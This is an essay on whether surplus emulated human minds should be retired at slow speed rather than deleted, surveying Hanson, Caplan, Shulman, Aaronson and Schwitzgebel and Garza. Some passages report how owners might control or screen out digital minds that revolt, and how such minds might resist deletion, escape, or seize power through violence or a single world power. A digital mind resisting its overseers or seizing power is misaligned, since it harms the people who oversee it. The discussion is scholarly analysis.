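# Slow-speed retirement of emulated minds as an alternative to deleting them

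## Emulated minds, their speeds, and why some become surplus

An emulated mind, or em, is a working software model of a particular person's brain, which behaves as that person would. Because an em is software, its owner can copy it, and can run it faster or slower than a human brain by giving it more or less computing power. Nobody has built one yet. The idea is old in science fiction and futurism, and philosophers have long used it to think about consciousness and personal identity.

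*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), gives the most detailed account of how a society of emulated minds, or ems, might work. In that society most workers are copies made for one short task, and a copy whose task is over must, in Hanson's phrase, "end or retire". A copy that retires stops working and runs on indefinitely at a much lower speed, which costs very little. A copy that ends is usually deleted, which erases its state so that nobody can restart it. The cost of a slow retirement and how long it could last depend on speeds, wages and growth rates in the em economy, and Hanson gives a numerical estimate for each.

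### What an em is, and how far off one is

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson described how an em would be made. A neuroscientist scans one person's brain in high spatial and chemical resolution. For every type of brain cell, researchers develop a mathematical model that maps incoming signals to outgoing signals and to changes inside the cell. They then combine the scan and the cell models into a model of that brain. If both are good enough, Hanson argues, the brain model must respond to any input as the original brain would, so with artificial eyes, ears and hands it could hold a conversation or do a job.

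*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report calls a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. Its example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if you ask about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

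Neuroscientists are a long way from emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded the individual spikes of at least 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a human-scale model, a 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons at Fudan University in China. It ran on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of the speed of a living brain, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The team largely guessed the wiring by extrapolating from a coarse MRI scan.

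*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists who were asked when someone would first emulate a human brain. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance by 2075, 50 percent by 2125 and 90 percent by 2200. Fewer than one in eight of those invited replied, and few respondents specialized in emulation, so these figures are best read as a rough indication of opinion in the field. The Asimov Press essay is more hopeful and describes the first human emulation as likely within the next few decades.

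### Copying and speed

An em's owner can copy it into any blank hardware of the right kind. The copy starts with the same memories and habits as the original, and the two diverge as their experiences differ. Someone can therefore train one em as a lawyer and then copy it a million times.

Speed is how much time a mind experiences per unit of calendar time, with an ordinary human at 1. The conversion is a multiplication:

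experienced time = calendar time × speed

An em at speed 1,000 lives through 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, in one calendar day. Hanson calls such a mind a kilo-em, and a mind at one-thousandth of human speed a milli-em. Running an em faster takes proportionally more hardware, because a brain works in parallel and extra processors can share the work. Hanson expects cost to be proportional to speed from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster. A mind at a million times human speed would then cost a billion times as much as a milli-em.

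### Hanson's baseline

Wages determine when an em no longer earns enough to cover its costs. If a job pays an em well above the cost of the computer it runs on, anyone with a suitable mind can profit by renting another computer and running a copy that works for slightly less. As others do the same, the wage falls until no profit is left. Hanson told io9 that the wage would then equal the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get at least two productive ems to compete for that type of job. With many copies, the training term shrinks almost to nothing. Wages can fall close to the hardware cost without perfect competition. Hanson expects nearly all wages to be within a factor of about four of that cost by the time about 1,000 scanned humans are competing, along with about 1,000 useful tweaks to their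 minds.

A typical emulated mind has little money to spare, and it must pay rent on the hardware that runs it even when it has no work.

Hanson estimates that the em economy would double about once a month, because factories could turn out workers as quickly as machines, removing the limit set by slow human population growth. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he compared this with a present doubling time of about 15 years. He uses the one-month figure to estimate that the typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed. He reasons that a mind has a useful career of about a century of experienced time, and that this career should fit into one doubling of the economy, because a slower em's job would change before its career was over. At 1,000 times human speed, an em experiences about 83 years in a month, which is close to a century.

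Hanson's estimates of career length vary. He gave "perhaps a subjective century" to Paula Klein, an editor at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, but several centuries to io9, and the summary of his book gives "a subjective few centuries". At speed 1,000, a career of 300 experienced years takes about three and a half months, during which the economy would double three or four times. That fits the baseline less well but doesn't refute it.

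Hanson observes that the foraging, farming and industrial eras each grew faster than the last, while each contained a roughly similar total number of people. If the pattern continues, the em era would last only a year or two of calendar time, and he does not claim to know what would follow. Two years of monthly doubling is 24 doublings, or growth by a factor of nearly 17 million. A worker at speed 1,000 would experience two thousand years during those two years.

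All of this depends on ems being the first cheap machines that can do most human jobs. Hanson defended that order of events by asking veteran AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. This argument looks much weaker now. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) call progress by the leading AI companies impressive and progress on fine-grained human brain emulation modest by comparison, and they allow that such emulations may not be feasible "for decades, if ever". If other software takes most jobs first, much of the labor market that Hanson describes may never form.

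### How a mind becomes surplus

A mind is surplus when nobody gains enough from its work to cover the cost of running it. In Hanson's scenario, this happens in two different ways.

The more common reason is that a copy finishes its task. Hanson uses the word "spur" for a copy that is made for one short task and then ends or retires. For example, an em might make a spur at the start of a working day that finishes by the end of it. Spurs save money on hardware. An em that works eight hours and then rests for sixteen occupies a computer for 24 hours, while a copy that starts fresh, works for eight hours and stops occupies it for only eight, a third of the cost per hour worked. Hanson also thinks ems might work twelve hours a day, which would make the saving a half, and this is presumably why his book gives a factor of two or three. The drawback is that whatever the spur learned on the job isn't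 passed on. Hanson still expects spurs to do most of the work in the em economy, many of them on tasks that take about an hour of experienced time, or 3.6 seconds of clock time at speed 1,000.

A spur saves money only if it stops when its work is done or slows down so far that its hardware costs almost nothing. If it kept running at full speed to rest and amuse itself, it would cost as much as an ordinary worker, and there would have been no point in making it.

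The other minds become surplus because they age. Hanson holds that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to an environment, lose flexibility as they accumulate experience. An em's mind can get steadily worse at learning new ways of doing things even when its hardware is as good as new. Eventually a younger em does the same job better for the same rent, and the older one cannot compete by working for less because wages are already so close to hardware cost. Hanson expects most workers to be near the age of peak productivity, which he puts at 50 or more experienced years, so most of them would not decline for some time.

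The claim about aging is an extrapolation from brains and other complex systems over much shorter spans, since nobody has run a human mind for 200 years. Bradley and Saad make a similar assumption in a thought experiment about an emulation named Emma, whose performance falls off sharply after more than a hundred experienced years. Instead of retiring her, the company that runs her repeatedly resets her to an earlier state in which she is rested and productive. For some work, it prefers a state in which she believes she has just come back from a good vacation. The story is meant to illustrate how badly a company might treat such a mind, not to forecast what companies will do, but it does expose a gap in the economic argument. An owner who keeps a saved copy of a worker in its prime never needs the old one, so aging creates surplus minds only where someone lets them grow old.

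Surplus spurs far outnumber retired ems. An em that makes one spur a day during a century-long career creates about 36,500 of them but retires only once.

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also expects short-lived copies. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 18* summarizes his argument that emulations would be so cheap to copy that it would often be convenient to make one for some purpose and turn it off afterwards. He adds that very short lives might also be optimal for some applications on other grounds. He says more bluntly than Hanson that turning off the copy is in a sense killing a person. He also thinks that working minds might be in a position much like slavery, and that employers might select them for liking it. Hanson's ems, by contrast, mostly make their spurs willingly and think of a spur's end as part of their own life that they choose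 not to remember.

### The dispute over monthly doubling

Hanson offers two arguments for a doubling time of weeks. The first starts from a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. The printer could reproduce itself in a week if the other half took no longer, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. The second returns to the comparison of eras. If the next era speeds up growth by about the same factor as farming or industry did, the economy doubles every one to four weeks or so. Hanson calls this second argument "only a weak clue". He uses one month as a working figure for the rest of the book.

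The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in June 2016, called monthly doubling the "single craziest claim" in *The Age of Em*. He granted that the printer argument has some surface appeal, but argued that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, among them zoning, regulation, natural resources and location. If ems turn out to be bad at even one crucial task, he argued, humans will have to do it at human speed. He gave the comparison of eras no weight. He wrote that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

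Hanson replied that a skeptic could have made the same case against the shift from foraging to farming, or from farming to industry. Such obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. His book is mainly about what happens afterwards. Caplan responded, also on Econlib, that a monthly doubling requires people to clear an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and that bigger and faster changes run into more of them. Even if ems arrive, he thought one in a million was a generous probability for monthly doubling, and he predicted that at least 95 percent of empirical growth economists would agree.

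Caplan has the stronger argument on the narrow question of evidence. The printer calculation relies on an assumption about the half of the machine that the printer cannot make, and the historical pattern consists of only two earlier jumps. Hanson's reply shows that a large jump in growth is possible, but not that this one would cut the doubling time to a month. But one in a million is an extremely confident estimate to base on common-sense skepticism, and an economy that can manufacture its workers would lack a constraint that has held back every economy so far.

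If Caplan is right that growth would at most double, an economy that now doubles every 15 years would still take about seven and a half. By Hanson's reasoning about careers, a mind could then fit a century of work into one doubling at only about 13 times human speed. This would remove the usual reason for expecting a typical speed of 1,000 times, although bosses and the operators of fast machinery might still run that quickly. Spurs would still make sense, because a copy that stops after eight hours saves two-thirds of its hardware however fast the economy grows. Old workers would probably stay employable for longer, since a mind that has stopped adapting copes better with a job that changes slowly.

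Caplan also disagrees with Hanson about who would be copied. In *My Questions For Bryan*, a later exchange on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that people would copy the most robot-like humans and treat the copies as slaves, in which case at least 90 percent of Hanson's details are wrong. Such owners would still have surplus minds, but much less reason to pay for their retirement.

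## What slow retirement is, and how it differs from deletion, archiving and merging

Slow retirement keeps an emulated mind running after its work ends, at a much lower speed than before and with no set end date. The retiree is the same mind that did the work and remembers doing it, so replacing it with a younger saved copy doesn't count. The retiree keeps having experiences, though fewer of them per calendar year. It doesn't earn enough to cover its hardware, so somebody has to pay for that, perhaps the retiree itself out of savings.

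"Much lower" has no exact threshold. An em that works at speed 1,000 and retires to speed 1 lives at the same pace as any human, and is slow only compared with its former colleagues. A mind at one-thousandth of human speed has the same thoughts it would have at any other speed and wouldn't feel drowsy, but the world outside seems to race, with a calendar day passing in about a minute and a half. If the em economy doubles every month, as in Hanson's baseline, it doubles every 44 minutes of the retiree's experience.

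Ordinary humans would be in much the same position. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes them as living far from the em cities, mostly retired comfortably on their investments in the em economy. They would think at a thousandth of the speed of a typical em.

### How the idea developed

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) described nearly every part of this arrangement but did not combine them. Hanson then called ems "uploads". Uploads could run at different speeds and save backups. If an accident destroyed an upload's brain and body, someone could install the latest backup in new ones. People who had diversified their investments could stop working and still get richer. If interest rates rose to match the speed of fast uploads, slower individuals would have a strong reason to save.

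He also thought that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, uploads might go crazy or slowly lose the ability to learn. If so, it might make sense to invest in training only backups saved before a critical age. He didn't discuss what would happen to the old uploads.

A copy that couldn't cover its expenses would be "evicted" from its brain and body. Hanson expected some people to refuse to make copies on these terms, and others to consider eviction little worse than getting too drunk to remember a party. He thought evolution would favor the second attitude. An upload that can run at any speed could also reduce its expenses by slowing down, but he didn't mention this.

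The collected debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues includes Carl Shulman's "'Evicting' Brain Emulations" and Hanson's "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". Hanson used nearly the same phrase in *The Age of Em*, according to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. He argued there that erasing the last copy of a trained emulated mind might be a great loss, but that deleting a copy made a few hours earlier would usually be a small one.

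By 2016 he had added the slower alternative. Older ems, he wrote in the *Introduction*, must end or retire "to an indefinite life at a much slower speed". He was more tentative about spurs, which end "or perhaps retire to a far slower speed". Just before handing in the final draft, he added a passage that he also published as a blog post, *The Ghosts Of Em*. In it, an em whose career and investments go badly can repeatedly cut back and slow down, and is erased only after a very long decline.

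### What retirees do, and who decides

The blog post's title comes from a comparison of slow retirees to ghosts. Hanson expects retirees to have less awareness, wealth, status and influence than working ems, and to be set in their ways. They may spend much of their time watching and judging working ems. Workers would rarely see them, because the usual view of a shared virtual space would leave out retirees (and spurs), though any em could ask to see them. Talking to them would take some trouble. Hanson thinks it would usually be wise to ignore retirees, because they would make poor allies and would sometimes hurt those who dealt with them.

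Contact would be awkward because retirees and workers run at such different speeds. If a retiree runs at one-thousandth of human speed and a worker at 1,000 times human speed, a question that the retiree answers in two seconds of its own time takes 33 minutes on the calendar, and the worker waits 23 days. The worker's eight-hour day lasts about three hundredths of a second for the retiree, which is too short to follow live. Hanson expects ems to keep audio-visual recordings of their lives, so a retiree that wanted to judge a worker could watch those instead.

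Retirees who run at the same speed can talk to each other normally. This may be one reason whole teams would retire together, which Hanson expects in mass labor markets, where team members are also created together and rarely mix with outsiders. In niche markets, he expects colleagues to coordinate less about when they retire.

Hanson doesn't name a standard retirement speed, but he gives some bounds. He expects working ems to run faster than one-thousandth of human speed, so a mind slower than that has almost certainly stopped working. He also expects speeds to clump into classes, each about eight times faster than the next. A mind that left a job at speed 1,000 and dropped one class at a time would need ten steps to reach a millionth of human speed. He expects ems to take their leisure at higher speeds than their work, but a retiree has no job to get back to, and so has less reason than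 a worker on a break to pay for speed.

Whether retiring is a choice depends on the mind. Old workers "must" retire or end, in Hanson's word, because they can no longer pay for their working speed, not because any law requires it. Retiring rather than ending also takes money, since Reason describes the alternative to erasure as having enough investment income. An em who no longer wants to be retired could probably end its life, because Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide.

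Spurs have less say by the time their task is done. Hanson expects owners to delete most of them, so retirement is the exception. Most ems remember agreeing beforehand to the purpose they were made for, and a spur's agreement may include its end. Reason's reviewer expects more resistance than Hanson does, but points out that a spur has only the energy and computing time its originator gave it for the task. If the originator set nothing aside for retirement, the spur can't choose it afterwards.

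### Deletion, archiving, merging and a full-speed pension

Slow retirement is one of several options that an owner, or the mind itself, could arrange when the mind's work is over. The options differ in whether the mind runs, whether it can notice what happens around it, whether anyone can restart it, and whether someone must keep paying.

| Arrangement | Running? | Able to notice events? | Restartable after a stop? | Continuing payment? |
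|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension at working speed | Yes | Yes, promptly | Only from a saved state | Yes, as much as for a worker |
| Slow retirement | Yes, slowly | Yes, after long delays | Only from a saved state | Yes, much less |
| Archiving | No | No | Yes | Yes, for storage |
| Merging into a sibling | Not as a separate mind | Only as part of the sibling | Only from a saved state | None beyond the sibling's own costs |
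| Deletion | No | No | No | None |

Most people today would take retirement to mean that an emulated mind stops working and lives on a pension, still running at its working speed. The retiree could keep up with its old friends and follow the news, but it would use as much hardware as a worker, in an economy where wages barely cover the cost of hardware.

Archiving would be routine in Hanson's scenario. He estimates that ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of experience, which is every 0.3 seconds of real time at speed 1,000. Deleting a running mind need not destroy its saved copies, but each copy preserves the mind only as it was when saved. If an owner deletes a 200-year-old worker and keeps a copy from when it was 50, someone can restart the 50-year-old, but the later 150 years are lost. Hanson expects ems to accept smaller losses of this kind. He suggests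 that people may replace a depressed or lovesick em with a version from before the trouble started instead of trying to cure it.

Merging would mean adding one copy's memories to another copy that shares most of its past. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion proposed it as a substitute for deletion, calling it "not killing, but re-merging", and admitted not knowing whether it is feasible. Merging would remove the main drawback of spurs, since the original would keep what the spur had learned, and nobody would have to pay for a second mind.

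Merging is also the least certain item in the table. An owner can delete, archive or slow down an em without knowing how its brain stores memories, but merging requires that knowledge. In 1994 Hanson wrote that the merging of copies would come when people understand the high-level organization of the brain, and that the upload era would then be over. In the book, he treats mind merging as a variation on his main scenario, because he assumes that brains are too complex for anyone to reorganize usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks.

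Even if merging worked, it would suit spurs better than old workers. A spur would bring back only an hour or a day of experience, while an old worker would bring back a century or more. In Hanson's theory, accumulated experience is what made the old worker inflexible, so a younger sibling that merged with it might become inflexible too.

### Where slow running shades into storage

An archived mind has a speed of zero, and an owner could slow a working mind to that point in small steps. It isn't obvious at which step the mind would stop being a retiree and become an archive. Hanson treats the difference as one of degree. He notes that people already speak of others as more or less alive and think of sleep as a partial death, and he expects ems to see slower minds as more ghostly.

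A retired mind could run so slowly that it never finishes a thought. Hanson reports a middle estimate of a ten-billionth of human speed for the lowest speed worth paying for. At that speed, a retiree would experience about six milliseconds in two years, which is his guess at how long the em era might last. That is far too short to notice anything, so for those two years the retiree would be no better off than a mind in an archive, even though somebody would be paying to keep the computer running.

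The speed a mind needs to finish a thought depends on how long its civilization lasts. If a simple thought takes a quarter of a second at human speed, a mind whose civilization lasts two years must run at about four billionths of human speed to finish one. If its civilization lasts 200 years, it needs only a hundredth of that speed. Two retirees could run at the same speed and in the same condition, and whether either ever finished a thought would depend on later history. Finishing a thought matters a great deal to a retiree, but it doesn't make the retiree a different kind of mind.

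Someone could instead store a mind on disk and run it at its old working speed for one minute a year. Reason's reviewer suggests something like this, with an em that archives itself and comes back from time to time to see what has happened. If the mind runs at 1,000 times human speed, one calendar minute gives it 16 hours and 40 minutes of experience, the same amount that a retiree gets by running all year at 1/526 of human speed.

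The mind that wakes once a year can hold an ordinary conversation with a working em while it is awake, but if something goes wrong the day after it stops, it won't find out for almost a year. The steady retiree would notice within minutes, since its quarter-second reaction takes about two minutes of calendar time, but it could hardly talk with a worker.

Yet the same computer could produce either life. A computer that can run one mind at speed 1,000 could be shared by 525,600 minds taking turns (ignoring the time needed to swap them). If each turn lasts a minute, each mind runs for one minute a year. If each turn lasts a millionth of a second, each mind gets about two turns a second, and each turn gives it a thousandth of a second of experience. Most people would call the first arrangement periodic revival from an archive and the second slow running. But the computer does the same amount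 of work in both, and every mind spends almost all of its time waiting in memory. The two differ only in the length of the turn, which could also be anything in between.

A better test of whether a mind has retired is whether it will have more experience under the arrangements already in place, without anyone making a new decision. Whether a processor is running it at a given instant is a poor test. A mind funded to run for one minute a year passes the better test, so it seems right to count it as an unusual sort of slow retiree. A mind stored on a disk with no revival date fails, because someone would have to decide to restart it, which it can't ask anyone to do while it is stored.

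A speed of zero, with no restart arranged, is therefore the only point on the scale where something changes in kind. Other thresholds, such as the speed needed to finish a thought or hold a conversation, depend on how long the civilization lasts or how fast the neighbors run. Even an archived mind differs from a deleted one, because someone could still restart it. Another commenter in the reading group raised the possibility that people might come to feel strongly that "he's dead" and "he's not running" mean different things when said of a program.

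A proposal from the same discussion complicates the phrase "no planned end". The commenter who suggested merging imagined a society that treats a person and all of that person's copies as one political "citizen unit", with a fixed number of votes, a basic income, and responsibility for supporting every copy it makes. A copy that had grown different enough could apply to leave and found its own unit. To keep the number of units from outgrowing the economy, the state would limit how many it admitted each year according to economic growth. Applicants not admitted could stay in their old unit until a place opened, or enter "a sort of suspended animation", running extremely slowly or not at all.

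An applicant that waits in this way hasn't retired, because it expects to return to normal speed. If its turn comes, how it waited makes little difference to it, since a year feels like about nine hours at one-thousandth of human speed and like no time at all in storage. But the proposal limits only admissions, not applications. If copies apply faster than the state admits them, the queue grows, and those near the back may wait for as long as the system lasts. An applicant running slowly at the back would in effect be a slow retiree. It could still give up its place and go back to its old unit, which an applicant in storage could not do unless somebody woke it to ask.

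## Whether ending a copy is a loss that calls for an alternative

Hanson's account of em society is a forecast, which leaves open whether anyone owes a surplus copy a retirement. The case for thinking so has four steps:

1. A copy that has begun a life of its own loses something when its owner deletes it.
2. Slow retirement prevents that loss.
3. Slow retirement is cheap.
4. Therefore, whoever makes copies should offer them slow retirement.

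Slow retirement prevents the loss only if a very slow life is worth having, and how much it costs depends on hardware prices and the return on savings. The case for it also depends on two moral claims, that deletion is a loss to the copy and that whoever made the copy ought to prevent that loss. People who agree on every number in Hanson's scenario can still disagree about both claims.

### What a deleted copy loses

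When an owner deletes a spur at the end of its working day, the em that made it survives, with every memory the spur had at the moment of the split. In 1994 Hanson compared an ending like this to getting too drunk to remember a party. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, ties the comparison to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that psychological connection matters in survival, not personal identity. This connection consists of things like memories and intentions, and can be direct or run through overlapping chains. By that measure, the surviving em is about as close to the spur as a drinker the next morning is to the drinker at the party, because each survivor has decades of the same memories and lacks a few hours.

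The drinker, though, is connected to the person who wakes up in the morning through a single brain. The spur is connected to the other em only through their shared past before the split, and the other em has had its own experiences since then. Shulman cites a 2009 survey asking philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a traveler's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveler survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveler dies. As Shulman notes, the survey asked only about a person's successor, and not about a sibling copied from the same ancestor, which is probably a harder case.

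In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) considers the ending of a copy from that copy's point of view. Suppose a machine scans you and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds you a new body. Would you agree to the trip if somebody would then shoot the original on Earth, quickly and painlessly? Many people who are happy to arrive on Mars would hate to be the one left behind, and a spur at the end of its shift is in that position.

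Aaronson later proposes a rule against any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts, perspectives or ideas, except possibly by their owner. The more valuable the thing is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace, the worse he considers its destruction. Deleting the last copy of an em should therefore count as murder, with society as the victim because it loses a unique store of knowledge and experience. If other copies exist, deletion is "at worst like property damage", because someone can restore the lost copy from a backup. Aaronson counts it as an advantage that his rule works without anyone knowing whether ems are conscious.

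However, a backup restores only what someone saved. A spur that has worked for a month differs from every other copy, and by Aaronson's own standard, deleting it destroys a month of thoughts that nobody can recover. His distinction between the last copy and all others works for exact duplicates, but copies diverge almost as soon as they start running. The bigger problem for slow retirement is that if the loss falls on society, an owner can prevent it by archiving the spur's final state without ever running it again. Aaronson's account therefore gives owners a good reason to archive surplus copies but no reason to run them at any speed, so the four-step argument needs a loss to the copy itself.

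One way to measure the loss is by the copy's unshared experience, meaning what it has lived through since the split or since its state was last saved. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, lean toward a similar view. They imagine a being that splits into five nearly identical beings, one of which is killed ten minutes later. This seems to them less of a tragedy than killing a unique being that never split. They are unsure how to judge such cases, though, and see no general reason to value duplicable lives less.

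At speed 1,000, a spur accumulates ten minutes of unshared experience in 0.6 seconds and a month of it in about 43 minutes. After a calendar month it would have a lifetime of such experience, and by any ordinary standard it would be a different person from its sibling. Small losses also add up, since an em that makes one eight-hour spur a day for a century discards about 33 years of experience. Someone who thinks each deletion is trivial has to explain why losing 33 years is trivial too. The best explanation may be that ordinary people also forget most of their afternoons within a few years, and few of them regard this as a partial death.

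Reason's reviewer quotes Hanson's remark that deleting a copy made a few hours ago is a small loss, and objects that each copy and spur would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. On this view, the loss is what the copy would have experienced next, which another copy's experiences can't replace. Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly imagine an eighty-year-old woman with ten years left to live and an artificial twin with a thousand, alike in every other relevant respect. They think destroying the twin would arguably be more tragic than killing the woman.

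| How someone might see deletion | Spur, ten experienced minutes after the split | Spur, one experienced month after the split | Last copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is like forgetting | A blank ten minutes | A blank month | Death, since nobody is left to wake up |
| It destroys what society can't replace | At worst property damage | Property damage, plus whatever the spur alone had learned | Murder |
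| It destroys unshared experience | Ten minutes | A month | A whole life |
| It ends a separate future | The spur's whole future | The spur's whole future | The copy's whole future |

Deleting a last copy is a grave loss under every view in the table. The views differ most on the ten-minute spur, and owners would delete far more short-lived spurs than any other kind of copy.

Deleting a copy seems comparable to forgetting if the copy has run for only ten minutes, since most people would give up ten minutes of memory without much regret. The comparison is much less convincing after a month, which is long enough to make a friend or change one's mind about something important. A spur that had done so would have reasons to go on that its sibling doesn't share. Measuring the loss by the copy's future avoids having to say when deletion starts to matter, but it implies that deleting a ten-minute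 spur is as bad as deleting a month-old one with the same prospects.

How much future a spur loses through deletion also depends on what would otherwise happen to it. A spur with no work or money can keep running only as long as someone else pays for it. Deleting it tonight takes away one day if it would otherwise be deleted tomorrow, but a whole retirement if it would otherwise be retired at slow speed. The better that slow life would be, the larger the loss.

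### Hanson on cheap life and cheap death

In 2008 Shulman objected to Hanson's scenario. He imagined Google about to evict millions of em copies of one mind, Alice, from their hardware. He called this the genocide of a tightly knit group and asked whether the Alices would go peacefully or use politics and violence to get the capital they needed to survive. He argued that if owners had enough control to make whole lineages submit, somebody could use the same control to have ems set up a single world power.

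In "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", an essay in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson wrote that ordinary people in poor cultures have accepted genocide, mass slavery, the killing of unproductive slaves and old people, and the starvation of the poor. He added that most of those cultures were not totalitarian, and that they found many ways for people to accept death when their time had come. In his view, modern people see death differently because they are rich and can afford "luxurious attitudes".

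The essay also mentions slow retirement, eight years before *The Age of Em*, as part of a bargain. Where ems are not slaves, Hanson wrote, the owner of a body might have to guarantee an em some minimum retirement, perhaps "immortality in some cheap slow-speed virtual reality", before the em would agree to a loan of the body. He added that em cultures that could avoid such guarantees, and seldom suffered revolts, should have a substantial competitive advantage. To do this, owners could fit bodies with devices that track and disable them when repossession is due, or bring in new versions gradually so that rebels find it hard to coordinate. They could also screen out ems that revolt in simulated tests, or let other copies of the same mind own the hardware and switch it off.

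If Hanson is right about competition, an owner who voluntarily offers retirement pays a cost that rivals avoid. That is a reason to expect few offers, but owners may still have a duty to make them. Employers who pay for safety equipment face similar pressure, and governments usually respond by requiring it of every employer. A retirement rule would be harder to enforce across countries if, as Shulman expects, a country without it could grow much faster.

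Hanson's historical examples are weak evidence about whether ending a copy is a loss. The cultures he describes accepted early death, but they also accepted slavery, and their acceptance doesn't show that slavery did the slaves no harm. He was addressing whether ems would revolt, and his examples are relevant to that.

The comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky include after the essay come closer to the moral question. Shulman had suggested that largely selfish humans making a deal among themselves would probably want to avoid Hanson's scenario. Hanson replied that if possible people could take part in the deal, they would prefer a chance at a short life to no life at all. Shulman answered that possible future people can't take part in current deals. Even if they could, Hanson's point would apply only to whether to create a copy. A spur at the end of its task has already had its short life, so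 it can gain or lose only what could come next.

### What a copy's consent proves

By 2010 Shulman thought that a great many ems would accept deletion. He calls a group of related ems a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, and he argues that competition would favor such groups.

Groups whose copies accept deletion can avoid the fatigue and boredom that make human productivity vary a great deal over a day. As in Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, an owner could keep going back to a saved state in which the em is at its best, though here each short job would get a fresh copy. Shulman estimates that this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. An owner could also try different teaching methods or software changes on thousands or millions of copies, use the best results as the template for the next generation,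 and delete the rest. Copies that accept deletion after a limited time also have no chance to drift away from the group's values, so members can trust each other without courts or contracts.

Ems that wanted to go on living would undermine these advantages by trying to escape. Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid another for computers, and the losing lineage can't afford to run. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily make up most of the em population in an unregulated market. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a country that allowed self-sacrificing ems might also soon overpower one that banned them, and he thinks only a global authority could reliably prevent this.

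An owner in Hanson's world might be able to say truthfully that nearly every copy it deletes is content to go, but that contentment would not be evidence of whether deletion is a loss. In Shulman's account, copies accept deletion because lineages that resisted it lost out, and this selection would operate whether deletion was a terrible loss or no loss at all. Shulman describes the mechanism "regardless of whether" ems have mental states, and his argument doesn't depend on their being right about their own interests.

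Consent could still change the size of the loss. If death is bad partly because it frustrates a person's plans, a copy that never wanted to keep living loses less than one that did. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended a similar view about servitude, arguing that it would not be wrong to create servants who enjoyed serving and would still want to serve after reasoning well about it.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) disagree with him in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. One of their examples is a talking cow that introduces itself to a diner as the dish of the day and is offended when he orders a salad. The cow consents enthusiastically to being eaten, but its makers have built it to think its life is worth less than a stranger's dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that makers should design any being with human moral status to appreciate its own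 value.

A conscious space probe is a harder example for Schwitzgebel and Garza. In one version, its makers build it to want nothing more than to dive into the Sun and send back its findings, and it dives joyfully at once. In the other, it grows up, goes to school, considers other values and eventually chooses the same mission. Schwitzgebel and Garza think only the second probe fully owns its decision. They conclude that makers owe any being that can reflect on its values a real opportunity to do so and perhaps to change them.

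Ems are at first better off than the cow in this respect. An em starts as a scan of a person who grew up among other people and could reject the idea that a copy's end resembles forgetting. If that person agrees to make spurs, each spur remembers a decision it reached freely. Choosing willing people to scan is different from making people willing. But Shulman expects owners to use educational experiments to strengthen the motives that make copies accept deletion. After enough generations, the copies might have had no more chance to refuse than the probe that dived at once.

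An em may freely consent to its end because it believes that its sibling's survival is as good as its own. Such an em doesn't necessarily value its life too little, but its belief about what matters in survival is true or false regardless of how it feels. If the belief is false, the em has mistakenly agreed to its own death.

### Whether the maker of a copy owes it a retirement

Even if a deleted copy does lose something, its maker might reply that the copy has no complaint, because it owes the maker its whole existence. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt. Their example is a robot with a fully human mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, the owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. The robot protests that it deserves to live as much as the owner does. The owner replies that it should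 be grateful for the two years, and that he would never have built it if he had known he would have to pay forever.

The owner's reasoning resembles a familiar defense of eating humanely raised meat. A rancher gives a steer a happy life that it wouldn't have had unless the rancher planned to kill it, so the whole arrangement is good for the steer. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether this works for steers. They reject it for minds like ours, using the example of a couple, Ana and Vijay, who have a happy child. On his ninth birthday, they decide to buy a boat instead of continuing to pay for him. They can't easily find anyone else to take him in, so they kill him painlessly. They reason that they would never have had him if they had been required to support him for longer, and that he has had eight good years.

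The fact that their child's life was worth starting doesn't give Ana and Vijay the right to end it when it gets expensive. This also answers Hanson's point about short lives, as far as it applies to copies that already exist. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that makers owe their creations more than they owe strangers, because they are responsible for the creature's existence and for much of its character. They compare the maker to a parent or a god, and say the maker must support the creature, or at least send it out into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life.

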